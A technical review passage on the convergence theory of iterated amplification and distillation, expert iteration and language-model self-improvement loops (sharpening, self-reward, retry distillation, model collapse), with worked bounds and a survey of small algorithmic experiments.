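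The repair is to train on estimates the search has already computed. When the search looks h moves ahead from a state, it also computes improved values for the states one move away. If the loop uses improved values of this kind in place of the old estimates, each round multiplies the error by at most γʰ, whatever m is. With training errors of up to ε and search errors of up to δ, the final loss is at most

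(2γʰε + δ) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γʰ)).

For γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and a perfect search, the bound falls quickly with depth:

| Moves of lookahead | Largest final loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.03 |

Deeper search reduces the effect of the search's own errors much less. With δ = 0.01, these errors add 0.24 to the bound when the search looks five moves ahead, and at least 0.1 at any depth. The number of lines of play in a full search also grows exponentially with depth. Even with two moves per state, looking 20 moves ahead means checking about a million.

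Efroni and colleagues did not prove that the unrepaired loop ever fails to converge. It converged in their noise-free experiments on a small grid, but it took up to about ten times as many simulated steps as the repaired version. They suggest that AlphaGo Zero could benefit from the repair.

### Learners that generalize

These bounds take ε as given, but when a learner sees only some of the states and generalizes to the rest, the error it adds can depend on the previous round's errors. *The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Winnicki, Lubars and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can make the loop diverge even though T shrinks errors.

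Their learner is linear, meaning it estimates a state's value as a weighted sum of a few numbers, called features, that describe the state. In their counterexample, two states have one feature each, equal to 1 and 2, so a model with weight θ estimates their values as θ and 2θ. The policy moves to the second state from either one. With γ = 0.9 and one step of evaluation, the training target for both states is 0.9 × 2θ = 1.8θ, plus a reward. No weight fits both targets, because the estimate for the second state is always twice the estimate for the first. The least-squares fit is 1.08θ plus a contribution from the rewards. If θ starts above zero and the rewards are not negative, θ grows by at least 8% every round, so the estimates grow without limit even though the true values are bounded.

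Let c be the largest factor by which the fitting step can magnify errors, which is 1.2 in this example. The theorem guarantees convergence to within a fixed error if

c · γᵐ⁺ʰ⁻¹ < 1,

where the loop looks h moves ahead and evaluates the chosen policy for m steps. The minimum therefore applies to lookahead and evaluation together, so more of one can make up for less of the other. In the example, m + h must be at least 3. The theorem also assumes that the states evaluated in each round determine all the weights and that the noise is bounded. The remaining error depends partly on how well the features can represent the true values.

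*Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, by Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), covers a more flexible learner. Each state is a point in a d-dimensional cube, and the learner estimates its value by averaging the search results for nearby points. The paper assumes finitely many moves, each with a bounded reward and a predictable next state, and a true value that changes only gradually from point to point. Under these assumptions, the loop brings the expected largest error below ε with a number of samples that grows roughly as ε⁻⁽ᵈ⁺⁴⁾. The paper also shows that every method needs at least about ε⁻⁽ᵈ⁺²⁾ samples in the worst case.

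In two dimensions, halving the error takes about 64 times as many samples. In ten, it takes about 16,000 times as many, and no method can guarantee that improvement with fewer than about 4,000 times as many. A Go board has 361 points, and in 361 dimensions the factor would be at least 10¹⁰⁹, so AlphaGo Zero's success must depend on structure in Go that this theorem does not use.

Shah and colleagues also found a gap in a 2006 proof about tree search. The search gives rarely tried moves a bonus so that it does not overlook a good one. The 2006 proof used a bonus that grows with the logarithm of the number of trials, but it assumed a kind of independence that does not hold inside a search tree. The new proof uses a bonus that grows as a power of the number of trials, as AlphaGo Zero's bonus did.

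### What AlphaZero's convergence depends on

A participant in Christiano's 2018 contest for objections to IDA asked which properties of AlphaZero make it converge so stably. In AlphaZero, a fixed calculation of who has won takes the place of H. This calculation is always correct, uses the whole board and is independent of the network. The participant suggested building a version without this independence to see whether it behaves more strangely.

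AlphaZero also has an opponent, which makes convergence harder to prove. T still shrinks errors if it takes the smallest sum instead of the largest on the opponent's turns. But the proof that policy iteration never makes the policy worse no longer works, because an update that maximizes for one player and minimizes for the other can lower the values. According to Winnicki and Srikant, Van der Wal showed in 1978 that a simple two-player version of policy iteration from 1969 can fail to converge.

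They prove that enough lookahead solves this problem in every discounted two-player zero-sum game with finitely many states. With γ = 0.9, their condition requires looking 36 moves ahead if the loop evaluates the new policies for one step, or 30 if it evaluates them for at least 43 steps. These depths are enough, but smaller ones might also work. AlphaZero explores only a small fraction of possible lines of play, so the theorem does not describe its search exactly.

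The most direct answer to the participant's question is in *On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games*, by Shah, Somani and colleagues (2020). Their loop, modelled on AlphaGo Zero, converges if it has three properties:

- **Improvement.** At any state, the search reduces the model's expected error to a chosen fraction ζ of its previous level.
- **Generalization.** If the training states represent the whole game well enough, the new model's error anywhere is at most c times the error of its training examples.
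- **Exploration.** The loop reaches such a set of states in a limited expected time.

Each round then multiplies the error by at most cζ, which must be below 1. A nearest-neighbour learner has c = 4 for the values, so to halve the error each round, the search must reduce it to an eighth. Shah and colleagues prove all three properties for tree search, nearest-neighbour learning and random exploration in games with predictable moves. They consider a complete proof of generalization for neural networks to be beyond existing techniques.

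### Keeping the best of several answers

Language models can use a simpler kind of search called best-of-N sampling. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward function scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. A new model learns to imitate the selected answers, and the process repeats.

*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proves that this loop converges if distillation is exact, the number of samples N is at least 2, and the original model gives every possible answer a nonzero probability. The limit is an equilibrium of a game in which two models each try to produce higher-scoring answers than the other. If each round also mixes in the original model in the right proportions, the loop instead converges to an equilibrium of a game that penalizes moving away from the original model.

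A short calculation shows how fast the unmixed loop can be. If the top-scoring answer has probability p at first, its probability after t rounds is

1 − (1 − p)^(Nᵗ).

With p = one in a million and N = 4, this chance is 65% after ten rounds and 98.5% after eleven. The original model would need about 4 million samples at once to reach 98.5%, so eleven rounds of distillation replace a very large number of copies, as distillation does in IDA.

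Exact distillation is a strong assumption here. After the first selection, the top answer has a probability of only four in a million, so a training set of 10,000 winners has about a 4% chance of containing it.

### Replacing the score with H's judgement

Suppose first that H scores moves or answers without help from the model, and always gives the same score in the same situation. The proofs do not assume that the reward is correct, so they all still apply, and the loop converges to whatever H scores highest. If H's score for each move is within δ of the true reward, a policy that is optimal by H's scores loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 for γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01. But H's scores have to be that accurate in every state the player could reach, including strange ones that H has never considered. In the best-of-N example, the one-in-a-million answer might have the top score only because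 H misjudges it, and the loop would find it as quickly as it would find a good one.

Two results show that repeatedly retraining a model on selected data moves it toward what the selector favors. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), people choose among a model's outputs and the next model trains on their choices. The expected reward, as measured by those choices, rises until the model produces only outputs with the highest reward. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) proves, for linear regression with a growing amount of data each round, that the estimate converges to the belief of the verifier that filters the data, which is the truth only if the verifier is unbiased. With a slightly biased verifier, the estimates can improve at first and later level off or get worse, so early progress does not show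 that the verifier can be trusted.

In IDA, H's judgement also depends on the model's answers. The contraction argument still works, but only if this dependence is weak. Suppose H's score for a move changes by at most λ when the model's estimates change by 1. By the same calculation as for T, each round multiplies differences by at most γ + λ, so convergence is guaranteed if γ + λ < 1. With γ = 0.9, this guarantee requires λ to be below 0.1.

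For example, a single state with a single move that earns 0.5 each time has a true value of 5. If H asks the model how good the state is and adds 5% of the reply to the score, the update is V → 0.5 + 0.95V, and the loop converges to 10, twice the true value. If H adds 20% of the reply, the update is V → 0.5 + 1.1V, and any positive estimate grows forever. So the independence that the contest participant noticed matters, because without it the loop may converge to a wrong answer or not converge at all. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses self-rewarding training, in which the model itself provides the score.

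Contraction doesn't help when answers are simply right or wrong, as in the shuffle problem. The proof for that problem relied on chains of subquestions that end.

The proof that policy iteration never makes things worse depends even more on a fixed score. It compares the old and new policies by the same rewards and requires H to choose the best option by them. If H's standards change with the model, each policy can be better than the last by the standards of its own round, while the series as a whole fails to improve or gets worse.

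The theorem about improvement, generalization and exploration needs the least change. Its conditions are about distance from the right values, so the same reasoning applies to any loop whose questions have right answers and whose errors are measurable distances from them. But tree search has the improvement property because the known reward makes T shrink errors. If H replaces the reward, someone has to prove the property for the particular way H splits questions and combines the answers.

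## Proofs for language models trained on their own answers

Some methods of training language models use no outside score. The model uses extra computation on a question, by writing out more steps, sampling many answers or trying again, and is then trained on the result. These methods are closer to IDA than expert iteration is, although a fixed rule such as "keep the most probable answer" replaces H's decomposition. The theorems about these loops differ most in their definition of improvement.

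### Longer chains from shorter ones

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies a variant of the shuffle problem in which each step can use a different shuffle. Each problem gives a starting position x₀ and a list of steps, x₁ = g₁(x₀), x₂ = g₂(x₁) and so on, where each g is a shuffle of the same few positions. The model writes out x₁, then x₂, and so on until the last step. Researchers call this step-by-step writing chain-of-thought reasoning.

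The model is a one-layer transformer, a minimal version of the network design behind language models. At each step, its attention layer has to find the latest position and the next shuffle in the text. A second component then applies the shuffle to the position. Longer problems contain more irrelevant text, which draws attention away from the position and the shuffle.

The length of chain the model can handle depends on which shuffles are allowed. If they are all rotations, only one moves a given position to another given position. The attention layer then learns from chains of one and two steps to find exactly the right shuffle, and the model can handle far longer chains. If all 120 shuffles of five positions are allowed, 24 of them move position 1 to position 3. Using the wrong shuffle therefore still gives the right answer about a fifth of the time, so training can leave some attention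 on the wrong shuffles. Here the theorem guarantees only that the model can handle chains twice as long as those in its training.

Self-training repeats the doubling. The model first learns chains of one and two steps from true answers. It then labels four-step chains by choosing the most probable answer at each step, trains on those labels, and repeats the process for eight steps, 16 steps and so on. The number of stages grows only with the logarithm of the final chain length, as with the halving rule.

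Choosing the most probable answer removes small errors, as rounding does, so they do not build up. The share of stray attention was below 1%, and doubling the length at most doubles it. The right answer therefore remains by far the most probable, so the labels for the next stage are exactly right. Training on those labels reduces the stray attention again.

In an experiment with all 120 shuffles, a model learned five-step chains from true answers and then trained on its own labels for chains of 10, 20 and 40 steps. It was then almost perfect on chains of up to 160 steps, where a chain counted as right only if every step was right.

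The proof covers one synthetic task with a very large vocabulary, with the two components trained separately. It also requires the model to apply every shuffle correctly after the first stage, because self-training never changes the component that applies shuffles. If the model had learned one of the 600 combinations of shuffle and position wrongly, about 6% of 40-step chains and 23% of 160-step chains would contain that combination, and the model would keep training on its own wrong labels for them. The true answers to short chains play the same role as the answers H gives alone in IDA.

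The finished model still writes out every step, whereas distillation in IDA would train it to give the last position in one call. If there are five or more possible positions, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do this for chains of every length unless the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal, which most theorists doubt.

### Sharpening

A language model that trains on its own output, without an answer key, cannot create new information, according to the data-processing inequality from information theory. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that it could still improve, because it may already contain information it cannot easily use. Finding the model's most probable answer to a prompt can be computationally intractable, even though computing the probability of a given answer is easy. They use the term "sharpening" for training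 that moves a model towards the answers it already rates most highly.

For example, suppose a model starts its answer with "A" 60% of the time and with "B" 40% of the time. Three continuations are equally likely after "A", and only one is possible after "B". The most probable complete answer is the one that starts with "B". It has probability 40%, and each of the others has probability 20%. A program that picks the most probable word at each step starts with "A", so it never finds the most probable answer. Sampling several complete answers and keeping the most probable one usually finds it.

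The simplest sharpening method is best-of-N sampling with the model's own probabilities as the scores, followed by training on the winners. The cost depends on the coverage coefficient C, the average over prompts of 1/p, where p is the probability that the original model gives its own top answer. Suppose the trained model should give that answer with probability at least 1 − δ on all but a share ε of prompts. The total number of samples needed grows roughly as

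C · log|Π| / (δε²),

where |Π| is the number of models the learner chooses among. This set must include a model that reproduces the selected answers. For a fixed δ, no method that draws a set number of samples per prompt can do much better in the worst case.

If every top answer has probability 2%, then C = 50. Fifty samples include the top answer 64% of the time, and 200 samples do so 98% of the time. Long top answers are much harder to sample. If each of 500 words has probability 90%, the whole answer has probability about 10⁻²³. Huang, Block and colleagues therefore also prove versions of the theorem for answers that come close to the top. They show that deliberate exploration can remove the dependence on C for some simple classes of model.

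In their experiments, training the small model Phi-3.5-Mini on the most probable of 50 sampled answers raised its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 19%, compared with picking the most probable word at each step. On easier school mathematics, the gain was 2%. Drawing more samples lowered accuracy in some cases, partly because short texts tend to be more probable, so the selection favoured answers that skipped the reasoning.

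### Many rounds of self-reward

The sharpening theorem covers one round, while *Why Self-Rewarding Works* analyses T rounds in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the current model gives it. With exact training, each round raises every answer's probability to some power above 1, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose a model gives three possible answers with probabilities 50%, 30% and 20%, and each round of training squares these probabilities and rescales them to total 100%. Over three rounds, the first answer rises to 66%, 87% and 98%, while the second falls to 24%, 11% and 2%. This helps if the first answer is right, but if the second is right, accuracy drops from 30% to 2%. The order of the answers never changes, so if the most likely answer is wrong at the start, further rounds cannot correct it.

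The paper's main theorem allows for limited data, with n pairs of answers in each round. Let κ₀ be the coverage coefficient of the starting model, and let c be the lowest probability that any model in the series gives to its own top answer on any prompt. Let γ be the smallest gap in log-probability between a model's top answer and the runner-up. Up to logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most

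(1 / (γδ√n)) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ].

Quadrupling the data halves the factor in front of the brackets. The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, which the paper describes as overcoming a poor starting model. By contrast, the paper proves that after a single round the failure rate is, in the worst case, at least about √(κ₀ log|Π| / n).

The upper bound supports this interpretation less than it appears to. Because c covers every round, including the start, 1/c is at least κ₀. The first term is therefore at least √κ₀, and extra rounds can at most halve the expression in brackets. If the starting model gives each top answer a probability of 1% and later models are more confident, then c = 0.01 and κ₀ = 100. With n = 10,000, the expression in brackets is 20 after one round and 13 after two, and then approaches 10. If the starting model had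 given each top answer a probability of 4%, the expression would have been 10 after the first round.

This theorem defines failure as low confidence, whether or not the answer is right, so a model that answers "zero" to every question with complete certainty has a failure rate of zero.

Later work supports the view that self-reward mostly brings out a model's existing preferences. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed a range of rewards based on a model's confidence or its agreement with itself, and found that all of them lead towards sharpening the initial model. In their experiments, accuracy rose and then fell under every method, and how soon it fell depended mainly on the initial model. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a sampling procedure that rivals strong reinforcement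 learning on reasoning problems without further training, which suggests that the model already had much of the ability.

Agreement between answers to different questions can be more informative. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, treat several self-improvement methods, including debate between models, as searches for a set of answers that predict one another well. They prove that this search, when guided by a pretrained model's estimates of which answers are plausible, maximizes a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, although that bound may still be low. The search needs the pretrained model because coherence alone cannot separate true answers from false ones that support one another, as the circular arithmetic example showed.

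### Trying again

*Beyond Self-Consistency* describes a loop that can reach the correct answer even when a model's most common answer is wrong. In one of its examples, a language model gave 11 independent answers to a competition problem about breaking a stick. Three were 1/10, two were the correct 63/256, and no other answer came up more than twice, so a vote would choose 1/10. When the model was instead given its previous solution each time and asked to solve the problem again, it reached 63/256 on the 11th attempt. The prompt described the solution only as a previous attempt, without suggesting that it was wrong.

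The paper models this process with the chances f and b that a retry fixes a wrong answer or breaks a right one. If both stay constant and add up to at most 1, then accuracy changes from one attempt to the next by the rule

new accuracy = f + (1 − f − b) · acc.

With f = 30%, b = 10% and a starting accuracy of 50%, the first retry fixes 15 of every 100 answers and breaks 5, so accuracy rises to 60%. The next two retries raise it to 66% and 69.6%. Accuracy approaches f/(f + b) = 75%, where each retry fixes 7.5 of every 100 answers and breaks just as many. For these values of f and b, the earlier condition for improvement, f(1 − acc) > b · acc, holds whenever accuracy is below 75%. A model that starts at 90% would fall to 84% after one retry.

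Distillation then trains the model with a frozen copy of the original model as the teacher. For first attempts, the model learns to answer as the teacher does after seeing a first attempt, and for retries, as the teacher does after seeing a second attempt. If every update copies these answer distributions exactly, as the theorem assumes, then after n updates the new model's k-th attempt has the same distribution as the original model's (n + 1)k-th attempt.

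The proof only has to count retries. Each update adds one of the original model's retries to the first attempt and one to the retry step. After n updates, the first attempt contains n original retries, and each later attempt adds n + 1 more. The k-th attempt therefore contains n + (n + 1)(k − 1) = (n + 1)k − 1 retries, the same number as the original model's attempt number (n + 1)k.

In the example, three updates raise first-attempt accuracy from 50% to 69.6%, which the original model reached on its fourth attempt. The updated model's second attempt reaches 74.3%, the same as the original model's eighth. More updates don't raise the limit of 75%, so distillation only makes the process faster. It helps under the same condition as retrying. In the shuffle problem, perfect distillation also only saves work, but there H's rule ensures that the limit is correct.

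The researchers measured the fix rate f and the break rate b for a language model with four billion parameters on two mathematics competitions. Ten retries raised its accuracy from 53.8% to 63.6%, with an average fix rate of 3.8% and an average break rate of 2.0%. Constant rates would have raised accuracy to only about 59%, so the rates probably changed during the retries. When the researchers showed the model a solution to an unrelated problem instead, the fix rate rose to 14.4%, but the break rate rose to 13.8% and accuracy fell to 50.6%.

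Training raised the same model's average first-attempt accuracy on five competitions from 55.8% to 61.9%. On six questions where most of the original model's answers were the same wrong answer, the share of right answers rose from 5.7% to 12.8%. A method that rewards agreement with the majority lowered it to 5.0%. The training only approximates the exact updates in the theorem, so these gains do not test the theorem directly.

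### When training on one's own output makes a model worse

Training a model on another model's answers can lose information even if nobody selects among the answers. Suppose a model gives a rare answer 1% of the time, and its successor learns only from 100 of its answers. There is a 37% chance that the rare answer is not among them. In that case, a successor that copies these examples exactly will never give the rare answer, and neither will any later model trained the same way.

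Researchers call the gradual loss of quality and variety over many such rounds model collapse. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, a model that generates handwritten digits produced badly degraded ones after 40 rounds of training on its own unfiltered output, but the digits stayed clear when an outside verifier filtered the output. Real data can also help, but researchers disagree about how much. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes one result in which stability requires a substantial share of real data, another in which collapse persists even when real and generated data are mixed, and an argument that accumulating data from all rounds only delays collapse.

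IDA has some protection because H works out new answers in every round. In the shuffle problem, H also looks up real shuffles, so each model gets information that did not come from the previous one. The protection is weak if H mostly passes on the model's replies.

Self-reward can also fail in a way that the theory of sharpening on a single prompt does not predict. He et al. found that training on majority votes was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently failed with 512 or more. In extreme cases, the model gives the same answer to every problem. Its votes are then unanimous, so it receives the maximum reward even though its accuracy is very low.

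Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the effect of the number of problems with a simple model of N yes-or-no questions. The log-odds of answering "yes" to question i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv,

where uᵢ affects only that question and v affects all of them, like a general tendency to say "yes". The number λ measures how strongly v affects each answer. Each question provides only 1/N of the training signal, so uᵢ changes more slowly when there are more questions. All the questions push on v, so its speed does not depend on N. A larger training set therefore gives a small shared bias more time to grow before the individual answers settle.

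With majority votes among three samples, a shared bias grows while the probabilities of "yes" are between about 21% and 79%, and shrinks outside that range. In Ding's simulations, collapse began when λ²NG reached about 2.6, where N is the number of questions and G is larger for models that start out less confident. If the model initially gives each favourite answer a probability of 62%, G is about 0.51, so the threshold is about 500 questions for λ = 0.1 and about 125 for λ = 0.2.

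Ding also trained a small transformer in this way. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. A reward for varied answers controlled the simplest shared bias, but another grew in its place and the model still lost accuracy. An IDA overseer who corrects errors by majority vote would use a similar signal, mixed with whatever the decomposition adds. Ding's model has no overseer, so it provides no threshold for that case.

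### Checks and the meaning of improvement

Several results suggest that lasting improvement needs a check that is more reliable than the model's answers. In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) model self-improvement using the gap between how well a model solves problems and how well it verifies solutions. They fit this theory to training runs to estimate where progress will stop. Experiments by He and colleagues used rewards based on tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it, and showed sustained improvement without the usual collapse.

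Stronger guarantees are possible with a verified reward. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds for a loop that keeps only the answers that pass verification. A better model gets more answers accepted and so has more training data in the next round, until the gains level off. The paper also gives conditions under which starting with easy tasks has better guarantees than training on a fixed mixture. IDA also starts with easy tasks, but it has to rely on H's decomposition instead of a verified reward.

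*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers programs that propose changes to themselves and a gate that must decide, in finite time, whether to accept each change. If proposals can refer to the gate, no gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. This is true even if the gate is hidden or makes random choices. Limiting the running time and the number of proposals makes such a gate possible, but only for improvement as measured by the limited test.

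The four main theorems use different measures of improvement:

| Loop | What increases | What ties it to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Longer chains | Length of the chains the model solves correctly | True answers to short chains |
| Sharpening | Probability of the original model's top answer | Top answers must tend to be right |
| Repeated self-reward | Probability of the final model's own top answer | Nothing in the theorem |
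| Retrying and distillation | Share of right answers | Fixes must outnumber breaks |

None of these proofs defines improvement as agreement with an overseer's values. The fix/break formula would still hold if "right" meant "what the overseer would endorse after careful thought". But someone would have to estimate f and b on questions whose answers the overseer cannot yet judge, which are the questions people want IDA for. The theorem about longer chains avoids this difficulty because a mistake in a single step is easy to recognise. The same argument would work for values only if H judged every small step correctly and a chain of correct judgements led to a conclusion H would endorse.

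## Experiments on small algorithmic tasks

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tried the whole loop with an ordinary neural network. Unlike a lookup table for one fixed shuffle, their network, a transformer, had to handle shuffles it had never seen, because it read a new one with each set of questions. They also tested four other tasks, training a fresh network for each:

| Task | What the network reads | What it must answer | Calls to H |
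|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle powers | A shuffle of 64 cards | Where a card lands after k shuffles, for k from 2 to 63 | 7,000 |
| Assignments | A function f of two numbers from 1 to 8, and 64 definitions such as x := 3 or x := f(y, z) | The value of one variable | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | A function that gives −1, 0 or 1 for each string of six bits | The sum over all strings that match a pattern such as 0∗∗1∗0 | 10,000 |
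| Union find | 64 vertices in eight trees, each tree with one labelled vertex | The label of the tree that contains a given vertex | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | A network of 64 vertices and 128 one-way links | The number of steps from one vertex to another | 24,000 |

For each task, H is a short program. To sum the values for a wildcard pattern, it queries the model for the sum with the first wildcard set to 0 and again with it set to 1, then adds the two results. H can also look up single facts, such as the effect of one shuffle or whether a link exists. These lookups are always correct and are the only source of ground truth in training.

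In the shortest-path task, the chains of subquestions don't have to end. To find the first step from x towards y, H asks the model the same question and treats the answer as one candidate. H gets a second candidate by either asking again or picking a random neighbour of x. H discards any candidate that is not next to x and, if both remain, keeps the one the model rates as closer to y. To find the distance from x to y, H asks for the first step and adds one to the model's answer for the distance from there to y.

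The induction on chains therefore does not apply, but a different argument shows that settled answers must be right. Suppose the model gives a whole-number distance for every pair of vertices with a route between them, and no neighbour has a smaller stated distance to the target than the model's chosen first step. Each move along the chosen steps then lowers the stated distance by one, until H can confirm the last link by lookup. The stated distance is therefore the length of a real route, so it can't be too short. It can't be too long either, because it grows by at most one per step when we work backwards from the target along the true shortest route.

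### An imitation of the overseer

Consulting a person for every training example would be too expensive, so Christiano and colleagues trained a second network, H′, to imitate H. Four processes ran in parallel:

1. H answered sampled questions with the model's help, and the system recorded every subquestion, reply and final answer.
2. H′ learned from these records to predict what H would ask and conclude.
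3. H′ took H's place and produced a much larger set of amplified answers.
4. X learned to give those answers in one call.

H′ only had to learn how to split questions and combine replies, without seeing a whole shuffle or graph. It had to keep learning throughout because the replies changed as X improved.

Training began with instances of size 8 and moved up to 64. The size increased whenever X matched at least 85% of the amplified answers it was learning from, which can be checked without knowing the true answers. For amplification, the system used a running average of X's weights over about 1,000 batches instead of the latest version. Early experiments suggested that this made training more stable.

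### Nearly as good as an answer key

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of network on true answers. The loop solved all five tasks and was at most modestly slower than this supervised training. OpenAI described the goal as matching supervised learning with less information, not surpassing it.

Supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples. The loop needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H per task, or 67,000 across all five tasks, because the rules for splitting a question are much simpler than the answers. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need far more calls, since imitating a person might require a high-quality language model.

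The loop used about twice as much computation per question as training alone. Each amplified answer took between 3 and 10 calls to both X and H′, and X then trained on it about ten times, so producing the answers took roughly as much computation as training on them. A parallel worker produced the answers, so training took no more wall-clock time.

The accuracy curves for the shuffle task show the error recurrence in practice. X was always less accurate than the composite it copied. The composite was slightly less accurate on questions at one level than X was on questions one level shallower, because it needed several correct replies at once. The errors stayed manageable, but even the worst-case bound allows only 31 distillation errors to accumulate over five levels, so the experiment provides little evidence about a loop with a hundred levels.

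### What the simplifications assume away

Christiano and colleagues list four simplifications, and each of them removes part of the five conditions for a proof.

In these experiments, a hand-coded program replaces the person. Its rules are correct, so the limit is right, and they guarantee that amplification helps whenever the model's replies are good. The program also costs almost nothing to run, which removes the largest uncertainty about cost. OpenAI said it left real people out of this first test because using them would add complications.

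All the tasks have known algorithms, so the researchers could generate true answers and confirm that a transformer can learn each task. This largely settles whether the learner can learn the amplified answers, but nobody could run the same check on the tasks IDA is meant for.

X copies the amplified answers directly. In many applications, the researchers would instead expect to learn a reward from those answers and train X to maximize it. Copying avoids the errors that arise when a model finds answers that the learned reward scores too highly, so the experiment tests whether errors stay bounded in an easier setting.

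Finally, the training questions covered the subquestions H would ask, so the coverage problem barely arose. For shuffles, the researchers gave equal weight to five ranges of k: 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63. Halving k moves it down one range, so H's subquestions are spread evenly over the lowest four ranges, and each of these ranges comes up only 1.25 times as often in H's work as in training.

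The experiment tested whether the loop stays stable when both X and H′ make mistakes, but it can't bound the error rate on questions outside the test distribution. If a network answers 10,000 random shuffle questions without a mistake, we can be 95% confident that it errs on less than 0.03% of such questions. But the chance that a random shuffle of 64 cards swaps two cards and leaves the rest in place is less than 1 in 10⁸⁵. The network could get every question about these two-card swaps wrong without affecting any test score.

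Self-correction would only partly close this gap. H can rename the cards at random, ask about the renamed shuffle, and translate the reply back. This corrects mistakes that depend on the cards' names, but it can't correct a mistake made on every swap of two cards, because renaming the cards only turns one swap into another. The repair procedure for the permanent doesn't have this limitation.

### Plans for harder tests

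Evans and colleagues planned three projects in 2019 to go beyond these experiments. They wanted to teach one model many kinds of decomposition and test it on problems larger than those in training. They were not working on the projects themselves and invited others to take them up.

The first project would use school mathematics. For example, to find the derivative of f(x) = x·g(x) + 3x³ at x = 1, with g(y) = y − 2, the model would expand f as a polynomial, differentiate it, and substitute 1 to get 9. An ordinary transformer had already scored 76% on problems like those in training but only 50% on problems with larger quantities, which left room to test whether decomposition helps with the harder ones. Another project would train a model on the internal steps of computer programs. Evans and colleagues expected distillation to be difficult in that project, with larger errors on unfamiliar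 inputs.

The third proposed project would let the system choose between a quick answer from the distilled model and a slower amplified one. If the model could estimate how likely it was to be wrong, the system could use amplification only where needed. This might keep some errors out of the next round, but only if these estimates remained reliable on unfamiliar questions.

The three projects seem not to have been carried out, although William Saunders, who co-wrote them, continued to work with the 2018 code. The code's original authors had warned that it was not meant for reproducing their results. Saunders added a logic task and a network that can vary its amount of computation. Richard Möhn then made the code run on an ordinary computer, as *rmoehn/amplification* documents, and added a way to inject errors into H's work. A tiny model needs about 4,000 training steps to reach nearly 100%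 accuracy on an easy version of the shuffle task.

Möhn wanted to know when amplification raises or lowers the failure rate, and so whether IDA needs explicit reliability amplification. *Announcing the Farlamp project* also proposes a version that uses reinforcement learning instead of copying. In the tiny runs, X became more reliable than the faulty composite that trained it. This can happen when a learner learns the general rule and treats scattered errors as noise. Möhn left alignment research in 2020 without writing the planned paper.

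### Longer sums and harder mazes

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) runs a much longer loop without an overseer. A small transformer with 14 million parameters is first trained on easy problems with correct answers. In each later round, it answers slightly harder problems and is trained on those answers along with all the earlier data. The loop works only if the network can already solve problems slightly harder than those it was trained on. This ability takes the place of H's decomposition.

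This was enough for some tasks. One network first learned to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. It then moved up one digit per round and reached nearly perfect accuracy at 100 digits. Another learned to copy strings of up to 10 digits and extended this to more than 120.

Performance on ordinary addition, written with the first digit first, collapsed within ten rounds. Many of the wrong answers were too short, so Lee and colleagues discarded any answer much shorter than the longest in its batch. With this filter, a network that started with 10-digit sums stayed above 98% accuracy up to 70 digits. The filter doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but someone has to notice how the network tends to fail.

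Multiplication needed more help. The network wrote out its intermediate steps and was first trained on correct answers for numbers of up to five digits. After seven rounds without filtering, it got only 13.7% of 6-by-6-digit products right. Lee and colleagues then trained five networks from different random starting points and kept only answers on which at least four agreed. For 5-by-6-digit products, the networks averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were right. With both voting and the length filter, the networks multiplied 9-by-9-digit numbers almost perfectly after 31 rounds.

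The vote improves the training data by discarding much of it. If the five networks were equally good and failed independently, at least four would be right on only about 3.5% of problems. The networks in fact differed widely, so the real share may be quite different, but the vote still selects for problems on which they agree. This could remove the hard cases that matter most for the next round of training.

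In the maze task, the network finds the shortest path between two points in a maze without loops. It first learned paths of up to 9 steps from true answers. Without filtering, its training data then got worse from round to round. When three networks had to agree on every answer, training reached paths of 30 steps. Checking paths against the maze also worked, and checking that each move was legal helped much more than checking that the path ended in the right place. Requiring the networks to agree did about as well as these checks.

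### When errors start an avalanche

Lee and colleagues call the collapse of a loop caused by its own errors an "error avalanche". To find out how much error triggers one, they added artificial mistakes to the reverse-addition data in round 5 or round 20 and continued for five more rounds.

The networks tolerated errors up to a threshold, beyond which accuracy crashed. The threshold was higher in round 20 than in round 5. Realistic mistakes, such as dropped digits or digits off by one, did more damage than random answers of the right length. A learner can ignore scattered noise more easily than a consistent wrong pattern, so the average error rate alone is not enough to predict whether accuracy will crash.

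With further training, the networks learned to add longer numbers but became less accurate on the 19-digit sums they had previously labelled wrongly. When a network's accuracy on the next length was below 98%, training the new network on more of the earlier network's answers made the new network worse.

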